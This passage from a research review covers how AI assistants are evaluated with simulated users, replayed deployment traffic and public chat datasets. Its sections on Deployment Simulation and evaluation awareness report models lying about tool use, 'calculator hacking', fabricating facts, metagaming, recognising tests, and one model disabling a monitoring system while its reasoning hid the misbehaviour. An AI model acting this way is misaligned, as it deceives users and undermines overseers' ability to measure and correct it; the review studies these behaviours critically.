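*Lost in Simulation* (January 2026) tested fewer tasks with a wider range of people. Participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria played customers in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the whole retail set five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent. They picked three tasks that the agent had completed in none of the five runs, three that it had completed in one, and so on up to five.

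The agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with US participants. On tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded in three out of five simulated runs, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. The researchers conclude that simulators underestimate agents on hard tasks and overestimate them on moderate ones.

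The result for hard tasks is partly built into the method. Tasks went into the hardest group because the simulated customer had failed every time, so people could only match it or do better. Five runs aren't many, either. A task with a true success rate of 30.8% would fail five times in a row with a probability of

$$(1-0.308)^5 \approx 0.16,$$

and the researchers had 115 tasks to choose from, so some of the hardest ones may just have been unlucky. When they later reran the simulation with a limit on politeness, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. The new prompt may have caused some of those moves, but so many suggest that the original labels weren't very stable. The result for moderate tasks is more convincing, because luck can push a middling score in either direction.

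The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both, agents did better on average with simulated customers than with people in the US. The studies appear to disagree only about hard tasks, where there is weak evidence that simulated customers make agents' scores too low. Hard tasks also made up an unusually large share of the 18 tasks. On the full retail set, the GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.8% of the time with a GPT-4o customer, so easier tasks must count for more there. An agent's overall score could therefore be too high even if its score on the hardest tasks was too low.

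The choice of simulator also affects an agent's score. The same agent's success rate on the full retail set was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Testing two agents with different simulated customers could easily rank them in the wrong order.

### Whom the simulator resembles

The study's most useful contribution is its comparison of groups of people. The researchers recruited US participants who described their everyday speech as Standard American English or as African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50.0%. Calibration error in this table is in percentage points.

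| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, AAVE, aged 55 or over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English, but more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers. The difference between the two groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people.

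It's not clear that dialect itself caused the difference. All the Standard American English speakers in the analysis were white and all the AAVE speakers were Black, and participants reported their own dialect. The two groups' messages were also similar in length and politeness. But the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% of those with Standard American English speakers.

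Giving the simulator local names and cities for its customers, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, didn't reliably help. Calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. The simulator's messages contained no obvious local expressions, so the improvement for India probably didn't come from imitating Indian customers better.

### People following a script

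The participants in both studies were also playing a role, which affects what counts as a customer's mistake. In *Lost in Simulation*, researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who was responsible for each failure.

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
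| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

If these samples are typical, the agent alone caused the failure in about 24% of all simulated conversations and about 13% of all conversations with people in the US. By this measure the agent did better with people, but the people's own mistakes lowered its success rate.

Some of those mistakes are realistic, since real customers also misread questions and leave things out. But a real customer with $1,131 left on a card knows it, whereas a participant may lose track of the third fallback option on an instruction sheet. A real customer can also change their mind halfway through without that being an error. Success rates may therefore be lower with role-playing participants than with real customers. But real customers might be angrier or more stubborn, which could make the agent's job harder. Neither study can separate these effects, so 63.6%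 is a better reference point for simulators than for real customer service.

### Adding a profile of the user

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou and colleagues reduced the problem by letting their 107 participants choose what to work on. Participants picked a maths problem they wanted help with, or picked or made up a topic for an email, story or blog post. They then worked with one of nine assistants and rated it from 1 to 10.

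Dou and colleagues used the resulting 909 conversations to test whether simulated users would lead to the same judgements as real people. A simulated user given only the task and told to think before writing averaged 89.5 words per message in maths tutoring, compared with 15.5 for people. They then gave it a profile of the person it was replacing, which GPT-4o had extracted from that person's conversation. Depending on the version, the profile could include which mathematical concepts the person understood, what kind of document they wanted, how they wrote, and how they responded to the assistant.

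To test the profiles, the researchers had GPT-4o rate the assistants in the simulated conversations and compared its ratings with people's across 27 groups (nine assistants at three difficulty levels or with three types of document). Using profiles raised Spearman's correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for document writing. When GPT-4o rated the original human conversations, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.89, so the best simulated users were not far below the human conversations in tutoring but well below them in document writing.

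These correlations are easier to achieve than they look. In document writing, people rated all the assistants about the same except for two small Phi-3 models, which did worse. If the six groups involving Phi-3 came last in both the human and the simulated ratings, and the order of the other 21 was random, the correlation would still average about 0.52. A simulation could therefore score 0.55 by doing little more than recognising the weakest assistants, and even a score of 0.70 may be limited evidence that it can distinguish between the good ones.

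More detailed profiles didn't always help. For tutoring, the best profile described only how the person interacted, such as how long their messages were and how often they asked for clarification. As the researchers added more information, the simulator followed the interaction instructions less well. The profiles came from the same conversations that the simulator was trying to reproduce, so the results show how well a simulator can imitate someone whose behaviour is already known. A developer with a new product and no users would have to borrow profiles from elsewhere.

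### Training a simulator on users' messages

Another approach is to train the simulator on what people typed. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping the Dialogue* to create UserLM. Ordinary assistant training teaches a model to write the assistant's next reply, but they trained UserLM to write the user's next message in conversations from WildChat.

Naous and colleagues also found that better assistants are worse at simulating users, and that UserLM was more realistic than assistants prompted to play users. When UserLM replaced a prompted assistant as the simulated user in coding and maths conversations, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They interpret the drop as evidence that assistants struggle with the way real users behave.

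A simulated user can also lower scores by failing to explain the task. The 451-person study tested UserLM and three other models trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour, and the agent succeeded less often with each of the four than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow complicated role instructions. UserLM, which was supposed to play the customer, sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

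In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) took the goals of 2,000 WildChat conversations, split each goal into one to seven requirements, and checked how many each simulated user conveyed. They also trained programs to detect simulated messages. They counted a conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80% of the requirements, ended properly, avoided faults such as copying out the instructions, and went undetected by at least one of three detectors.

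| User | Requirements conveyed | Conversations that fooled a detector | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| SFTUser-14B | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real people | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

The original UserLM left out more than a third of the requirements on average. This supports the view that some of GPT-4o's 17-point drop came from missing information, although the tasks were different. The test is also imperfect, since real people scored only 80.2% and some of their conversations failed the basic quality checks.

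UserLM-2.0 is the researchers' own attempt to solve the problem. They began with a model trained on WildChat users' messages, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a numerical reward for each attempt:

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

Coverage rewards the model for conveying the requirements, naturalness rewards it for fooling a detector, and termination rewards it for stopping only when it has conveyed everything. Quality is either 0 or 1. A basic fault, such as switching to the assistant's role, sets quality to 0 and cancels the whole reward.

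Within 75 training steps, the model learned to fool a fixed detector by writing long messages in short conversations. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the model's latest output. The resulting model, UserLM-2.0, came closer to how people reveal a task. Real users conveyed 56% of their requirements in the first message, while the prompted models examined conveyed 70% to 77%. Real users also repeated 38.8% of their requirements, and UserLM-2.0 repeated 39.0%.

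UserLM-2.0 is still fairly easy to recognise. A detector trained specifically on the model gave its conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, compared with 96.4% for people's. The equivalent figure for the model before reinforcement learning was 25.3%, so the extra training made it more useful but easier for a specialised detector to spot. The model also performs poorly on long requests. With seven requirements, only 12.6% of its conversations were valid, compared with about 82% of real ones.

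Researchers disagree about whether a language model can judge naturalness during training. Gul and colleagues got worse results with LLM judges than with no reward for naturalness. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), however, reports good results with a judge that compares each message with the one the real user wrote. Training with this reward beat two alternatives in both automated and human evaluations. The disagreement may come from how the researchers checked their results, since a message can convince a reader that a person wrote it and still contain patterns that a trained detector recognises.

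### Difficult customers

Stanford's *HumanLM* (2026) trains a simulator to infer a user's beliefs and emotions before writing a response. In a test with 111 participants, it did best on both similarity to real responses and human-likeness. But the version trained on opinions scored only 46.9 on the User-Sim Index, the lowest of the 31 models. Training on opinions evidently didn't prepare it to follow a customer's instructions.

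In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. From these they identified 13 awkward user behaviours, such as judging an answer by an unstated standard, adding requirements late, and refusing to answer a question. They trained a model to show these behaviours at suitable moments in customer service conversations.

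On a five-part version of the User-Sim Index that omits the survey, the larger MIMESIS model scored 80.2, compared with 80.4 for Osim-8B, an existing trained simulator, 76.7 for GPT-5.5 and 91.8 for people. The main advantage of MIMESIS was its low calibration error of 0.069. Osim-8B's error was about twice as large (0.135), and GPT-5.5's was larger still (0.188).

That advantage may be overstated. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users. This figure and their other scores for people are identical to those in the 451-person study, which used GPT-5.2 as the agent. If they reused that study's human results, they compared GPT-5.5's performance with simulated users to GPT-5.2's performance with real people. Some of the 20-point advantage they found when leading models played the customers would then come from the better agent. A simulator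 that was harder to serve than people could also appear well calibrated, because the added difficulty would offset the agent's improvement.

The simulator was useful for training. Agents that practised with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 across eight test environments, compared with 26.1 for agents that practised with GPT-5.5, and they did better with all nine simulated users that were new to them. Those users were all language models, so the experiment doesn't show that people would notice a difference.

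Health conversations are harder to use for this kind of training because a simulator trained on them might repeat personal details. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated patients that avoid this problem. Their medical cases come from the objectives of the Korean medical licensing exam, and only the frequency of each type of behaviour comes from 10,965 real health conversations. This protects the people in the logs, but a simulator can't learn from frequencies how a worried person words a question.

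### Reactions to a bad assistant

A simulated user trained on conversations with one assistant may not react realistically to a different one. This matters because developers use simulators mainly to test new assistants, some of which will be worse than the old one. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a Google experiment designed to check for this problem. Paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant, without knowing that there were two versions. One was helpful, while the other misinterpreted keywords, strayed off topic and used a deliberately poor search tool. After each conversation, participants reviewed it and reported how satisfied or frustrated they had been at every turn.

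*ConvApparel* (2026) reports 4,146 conversations with 897 participants. About 80% of the tasks went to the good assistant. The researchers built three simulated shoppers with Google's Gemini models. One had only a prompt, another also received examples of similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on human conversations. For the main test, the researchers gave the two that used human data only conversations with the good assistant, then paired them with the bad one.

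The prompted shopper mostly stayed polite and patient. The other two became noticeably more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as real people had. This change in behavior is better evidence of realism than matching average message length, because the simulators had to respond to a situation they hadn't seen. But a trained detector still identified nearly all the simulated conversations, partly by their perfect grammar and predictable turn-taking.

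The test covers only one kind of bad assistant. Good assistants also fail sometimes, so the training conversations may already have included a few annoyed shoppers for the simulated users to imitate. An assistant that confidently invents a returns policy would be a different challenge, because a shopper might not realise anything was wrong. The participants may also have been unusually tolerant, because the researchers had told them the assistant was an experimental prototype that might not work well, and none of them needed the clothes.

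## Replaying deployment traffic through a new model

A company that already runs a chatbot has another source of realistic test messages: what its users typed to the current version. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called Deployment Simulation, which uses these messages to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

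1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations, after removing account details and other identifying information. Keep each message and everything before it (the prefix), and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add any to the list.
4. Grade every reply for each behaviour on the list. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
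5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

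GPT-5 Thinking did all the grading, both for the forecasts and for the later measurements. An accurate forecast therefore means only that the graders flagged about as many real replies as expected. A forecast can be accurate even if a grader misclassifies jokes as threats, because it will make the same error both times.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues measure the error of a forecast $p$ against the actual rate $r$ as

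$$\max\left(\frac{p}{r},\ \frac{r}{p}\right).$$

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, made from conversations with GPT-5.2, as rates per 100,000 replies.

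| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

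Calculator hacking and lying about tools both roughly tripled from one model to the next. The forecast was almost exactly right for lying about tools, but it showed a steep fall in calculator hacking.

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in these ChatGPT releases. When they later simulated GPT-5.1's release, the automated search found calculator hacking, so they conclude the method would have caught it in time. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it.

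To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the prefixes then match real use, so any remaining gap comes from the replay software or its tools. This gap was the main source of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since fixed the most likely cause, that the replays ran on different software from the real service.

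Forecasting that nothing will change takes much less work. Deployment Simulation did better than that forecast on only 11 of the 20 behaviours and was no better overall. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which the researchers consider the most important. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before release which ones those will be.

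The other comparison was with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a conventional safety test made of real messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Its scores are far from actual rates. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 15.9% of the test's prompts about hate, while the graders flagged hate in 0.038% of its real replies. The researchers therefore checked whether the test score at least moved in the same direction as the actual rate. Across three releases, rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

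Three of the conventional test's six misses involve extremism, where no model gave an unsafe reply, so the test predicted no change. Without those three, replay was right on 9 of 10 changes and the conventional test on 7, which is weak evidence of a difference. Across all 27 changes, large and small, replay was right on 20 and the conventional test on 16.

Both methods in this comparison use messages from real people, so the result is evidence for using a representative sample rather than a selection of difficult cases. It doesn't show how Deployment Simulation compares with templates or simulated users, because the researchers didn't test those as forecasts.

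Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also made after its release. The team registered a first set before the release, improved the replay software afterwards, and registered a new set on 20 April 2026. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

### How many replays a rare behaviour needs

Most of these behaviours are too rare for a test of ordinary size. Suppose one occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and a developer tries 300 representative prompts. The chance of seeing no cases at all is

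$$(1 - 0.0001)^{300} \approx 0.97.$$

The developer would get a perfect score 97% of the time and learn almost nothing from it. With 100,000 replays, they should see about ten cases, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000.

Ten cases still give only a rough estimate. If the true average is ten, the count will fall anywhere between 5 and 15 about 92% of the time just by chance. A developer could notice a threefold increase in how common a behaviour is, but not a 20% increase.

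Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that a behaviour must occur in about 3 of every 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replays. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more data, because somebody has to recognise it as a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour is nearly certain to appear that often if its expected count is about 20, which is again a rate of roughly 3 in 100,000.

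Failures are far easier to find with difficult prompts. At GPT-5.1's failure rate, 300 of the challenging prompts about hate would produce about 48 unsafe replies. Such prompts are useful for fixing a model and for checking dangers too rare to appear in a random sample, but they can't be used to estimate how often users will encounter these failures.

### Whether the model recognises a test

Realistic messages can also reduce evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will treat users.

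*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), from OpenAI, tracks how often the model o3 mentioned an alignment test in its written reasoning during part of its training. When given such tests, o3 did this in 2% of attempts at the start and 20.6% by the end, even though this stage of training included no alignment tests. Earlier work on o3 had found that these thoughts affected how often it misbehaved. The article also describes a broader habit called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it, whether or not it thinks it is in a test.

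Williams and colleagues measured both habits in GPT-5.2, using real conversations, replayed ones and several conventional tests. They also had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify each finished conversation as a test or not.

| Material | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning shows metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
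| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (maths competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

GPT-5.2 identified the conventional tests very easily. Its reasoning suggests that it relied on obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The format can give a test away even when the material is real, as in SWE-bench, which consists of real bug reports from software projects. On AIME, GPT-5.2 could recognise the maths problems as a test when asked, but it rarely thought about being tested unprompted while solving them.

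None of the conventional tests used templated dialogues or simulated customers, so these figures don't show how easily models recognize those as tests. The replays were also the easiest possible case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. When a new model continues an older model's conversation, the older model's replies are presented as its own, and it might detect that they differ from what it would have written.

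### Simulated tools

Software agents are harder to replay than chatbots because a single reply can involve hundreds of tool calls. The recorded tool outputs came from the old model's commands, and the new model may issue different ones. Connecting the new model to live systems would be dangerous because it could delete files or leak data, which are among the harms the developer is trying to forecast.

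Williams and colleagues had another language model write the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. This tool simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only versions of online services. It could also run some commands in the copied code instead of predicting their results.

Realism was tested by giving a judge model one real and one simulated ending to the same task and asking it to identify the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of these resources. Random guessing would give 50%. But GPT-5.4 served as both the simulator and the judge, so the judge may have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

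OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later use of the method, in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

It could have another cause, though. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so the last figure isn't a fair baseline for Astra, which may mention tests more often in real use too. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This rules out voiced suspicion as the main explanation, but not suspicion that Astra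 left out of its written reasoning. The same document reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

OpenAI puts more weight on the judge test, in which Sol mistook Astra's simulated sessions for the real ones 42.6% of the time. But the test measures whether Sol can spot the difference when it sees both versions together, not what Astra suspected while working on the task.

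### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's logs. To find out how much that matters, Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, had five OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the results with rates from the private logs.

The public WildChat conversations worked surprisingly well even though they were two to three years old. For the three models that Williams and colleagues tested with both datasets, the average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at close to its real rate, although the conversations took place long before that model existed.

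Individual forecasts could be much worse. In the five-model study, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. For a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast anywhere from about 1 to 110 in 100,000. This accuracy is enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, because the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, but it's much less useful for deciding whether a new model is safer than the last one. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

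The forecasts were least accurate for six behaviours involving agents and tools, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for misalignment behaviours, since six of those eight behaviours are the agentic ones. A few very large errors may have dominated one average and not the other. Either way, WildChat is a poor source for this purpose, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

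Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to judge honesty. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts for concealed uncertainty became about three times worse, probably because a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses entirely generated conversations to test for serious misalignment. The two rankings of these 11 models were almost identical ($\rho = 0.973$), with 53 of 55 pairs in the same order.

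This result supports using generated tests to rank models, but it's less clear that either method measures what it is meant to measure. Petri tests for dangers such as deception and resistance to oversight, while most WildChat users wanted ordinary help, and some just said hello. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect general quality, such as how often a model invents facts or handles refusals badly. Models also improved over time on both measures, which makes it easier for the two rankings to agree. Changing the judge to o3 barely altered the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out a bias toward OpenAI's models.

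An outside evaluator can therefore use public conversations to look for common failures in ordinary chat and roughly estimate how often they occur. But the evaluator can't check these forecasts, because only the developer has the logs. Sheahan and Carroll checked theirs only for OpenAI's models, and WildChat may suit those models best because its users were talking to earlier OpenAI models. The two researchers call for newer public collections that include long sessions with tools, which would need users' consent and careful protection of their privacy.

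### One reply at a time

Deployment Simulation stops after one reply because the rest of the recorded conversation may not fit the new model's reply. Suppose the old assistant asked "Shall I book the cheaper hotel?" and the user typed "yes". If the new model instead asks "Do you need parking?" and a program replays the recorded "yes", the user appears to request parking and never agrees to the hotel. The transcript looks normal, so a grader might blame the new model for failing to make the booking.

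Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe the same problem at Meta, where messages such as "yes", "that one" and "how?" can become incoherent. They use a simulated user to adapt the recorded messages to the new replies, which again raises the question of how closely a simulated user resembles a person.

A single reply is enough to catch a model that invents a search result or produces disallowed content, but it reveals much less about whether the model would have completed the user's task. As with WildBench, it can't show whether a model would be misled by its own premature answers, because all the earlier replies come from the old model. The new model may be hampered by mistakes, or helped by a clarifying question, that it would never have produced itself.

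Using prefixes from an older model seems to matter only moderately for the behaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked. GPT-5.4's rates after GPT-5.2's prefixes were within a factor of about 2.5 of its rates after its own. The researchers also tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts. But the two models are closely related, and conversations with another company's model might develop very differently. A grader can also find the tracked behaviours in a single reply, whereas a customer who has to explain the same problem four times has a bad experience even if none of the four replies breaks a rule.

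### Rare harms and new uses

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of never appearing in a million replays. Yet it would occur about ten times a day in a service that handled 100 million conversations daily. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate for it. For example, if 1 in 1,000 conversations is about poisons but half of the sample is, each failure in that half would count as 1/500 of a failure in the final estimate. This helps only if the developer knows which conversations are risky and the logs contain enough of them.

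Old logs also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. Users of a chatbot that can't open their email don't ask it to answer their email, so replaying their conversations won't show how its successor handles an inbox. Williams and colleagues warn that their results, which come from fairly similar models, aren't evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. They also left out conversations with attached files, so their forecasts don't cover people who upload contracts or medical results.

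Traffic keeps changing even without new features. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time. The researchers think using only the most recent conversations would reduce the error this causes. That wouldn't help with a feature nobody has used yet, so a developer would still have to write test messages for it or have a model write them.

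## Whose conversations the public records contain

Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, found that a simple classifier can often tell from a user's messages which public collection of chatbot conversations they came from. This would be hard if the collections all represented users in general. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven collections, hid the assistant's replies, and deleted obvious giveaways, such as the "NAME_1" that replaces people's names in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A small language model converted each conversation to a vector, and the classifier learned to match vectors to collections.

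The classifier picked the right collection 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. It did best (86.0%) on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that Anthropic paid crowd workers to hold, and worst (25.7%) on the larger WildChat release. It often confused that release with the first WildChat release, which makes sense because both come from the same project. When it had only those two to choose from, it was still right 62.8% of the time.

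The length of a conversation is little help in identifying which dataset it came from. A classifier choosing among WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareChat was 72.5% accurate. Its accuracy was 68.8% when given only the user's first message, and 38.8%, barely better than guessing, when given only the number of turns and words.

Suh and Chang then had a language model label conversations by topic, type of task and how later messages relate to earlier ones. For each pair of collections, they selected subsets with equal shares of every label and the same average number and length of messages. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points (from 78.7% to 74.9% for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M).

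This doesn't prove that the two groups of users write differently about the same things. There were only nine broad topics, so "technology" could mostly mean Python in one collection and phones in another, and the shares would still match. But checking a benchmark against its source with broad categories, as Lv and colleagues did for RealClawBench, can miss differences that a classifier easily detects, even when every category matches.

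### How people end up in a collection

The labels come from the AI Observatory, a 2026 project led by Shayne Longpre and Anka Reuel. The table shows some of them for three collections, as percentages of conversations. A conversation can have several labels. ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that people posted to a website of that name.

| Label | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
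| Arts and entertainment | 62.1 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| Technology | 45.3 | 46.5 | 66.1 |
| Role-play or social simulation | 3.0 | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| Adult or illicit content | 4.6 | 10.4 | 1.8 |
| A later message builds on the earlier task | 30.2 | 22.4 | 60.5 |

Some of these differences probably come from how the conversations were collected. People who post their conversations for others to read are likely to choose productive ones and unlikely to choose erotic stories. Visitors to a site for comparing models may try one odd request after another. Payment has the most obvious effect. For part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic told paid workers to provoke harmful replies and then choose the more harmful of two, so those requests are weak evidence of how often ordinary users try to provoke such replies.

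Yan and colleagues argue that people behave more respectably when they know researchers will read their messages. ShareChat partly avoids this problem because its users had their conversations before deciding to share them, though they could still leave out anything embarrassing.

Filtering also changes the mix. The open version of the larger WildChat release is about a third smaller because it leaves out toxic conversations, so a benchmark built from it would be a poor test of how an assistant handles abuse. The collections also differ in date, with LMSYS-Chat-1M ending in August 2023 and another of the seven, a set of Arena votes, covering April to July 2025. Suh and Chang can't say how much each factor contributes, because no two collections differ in only one factor.

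### Simulated users that learn from different people

In the second half of the study, Suh and Chang trained simulated users on these collections, fine-tuning a separate copy of the same base model on each. They then gave the simulated users 100 school maths problems from GSM8K and 100 programming problems from HumanEval. Each simulated user had to explain the problem to an assistant in messages of 3 to 25 words, without copying it out, and the assistant could reply up to eight times. The assistants were Qwen2.5-14B and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of 500 conversations in which the assistant solved the problem.

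| Simulated user trained on | Qwen, maths | Llama, maths | Qwen, programming | Llama, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | 9.6 | 10.0 | 14.2 | 8.4 |
| WildChat, larger release | 16.2 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 18.2 | 17.6 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| ShareChat | 26.8 | 22.0 | 17.0 | 12.0 |
| ShareGPT | 24.8 | 14.4 | 21.2 | 9.8 |
| Arena votes | 13.0 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 7.2 |
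| HH-RLHF | 12.6 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 7.8 |

Qwen's success rate on the same maths problems ranges from 9.6% to 26.8%, depending on the simulated user. The two assistants look equal when the user model is trained on the first WildChat release, but Qwen is 10.4 points ahead, with a margin of error of 4 points, when it is trained on ShareGPT. Someone deciding whether the bigger model is worth its cost could therefore reach opposite conclusions, even though both simulated users were trained on real conversations.

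Suh and Chang go further and say that the choice of collection affects which assistant appears better. Their table doesn't really support this. Qwen leads in 13 of the 14 comparisons and trails by 0.4 points in the other, well within the margin of error. So the order stayed the same while the size of the gap changed, as in several of the generated tests.

The success rates are also suspiciously low for school maths, probably because the user models explained the problems badly, as the original UserLM did when it left out more than a third of its requirements. If so, the table partly measures how well each user model can pass on a maths problem, whereas many of the people in each collection would simply paste it in. Some of the variation may also come from training itself, since this test used only one user model per collection and a second trained on the same conversations might have scored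 differently.

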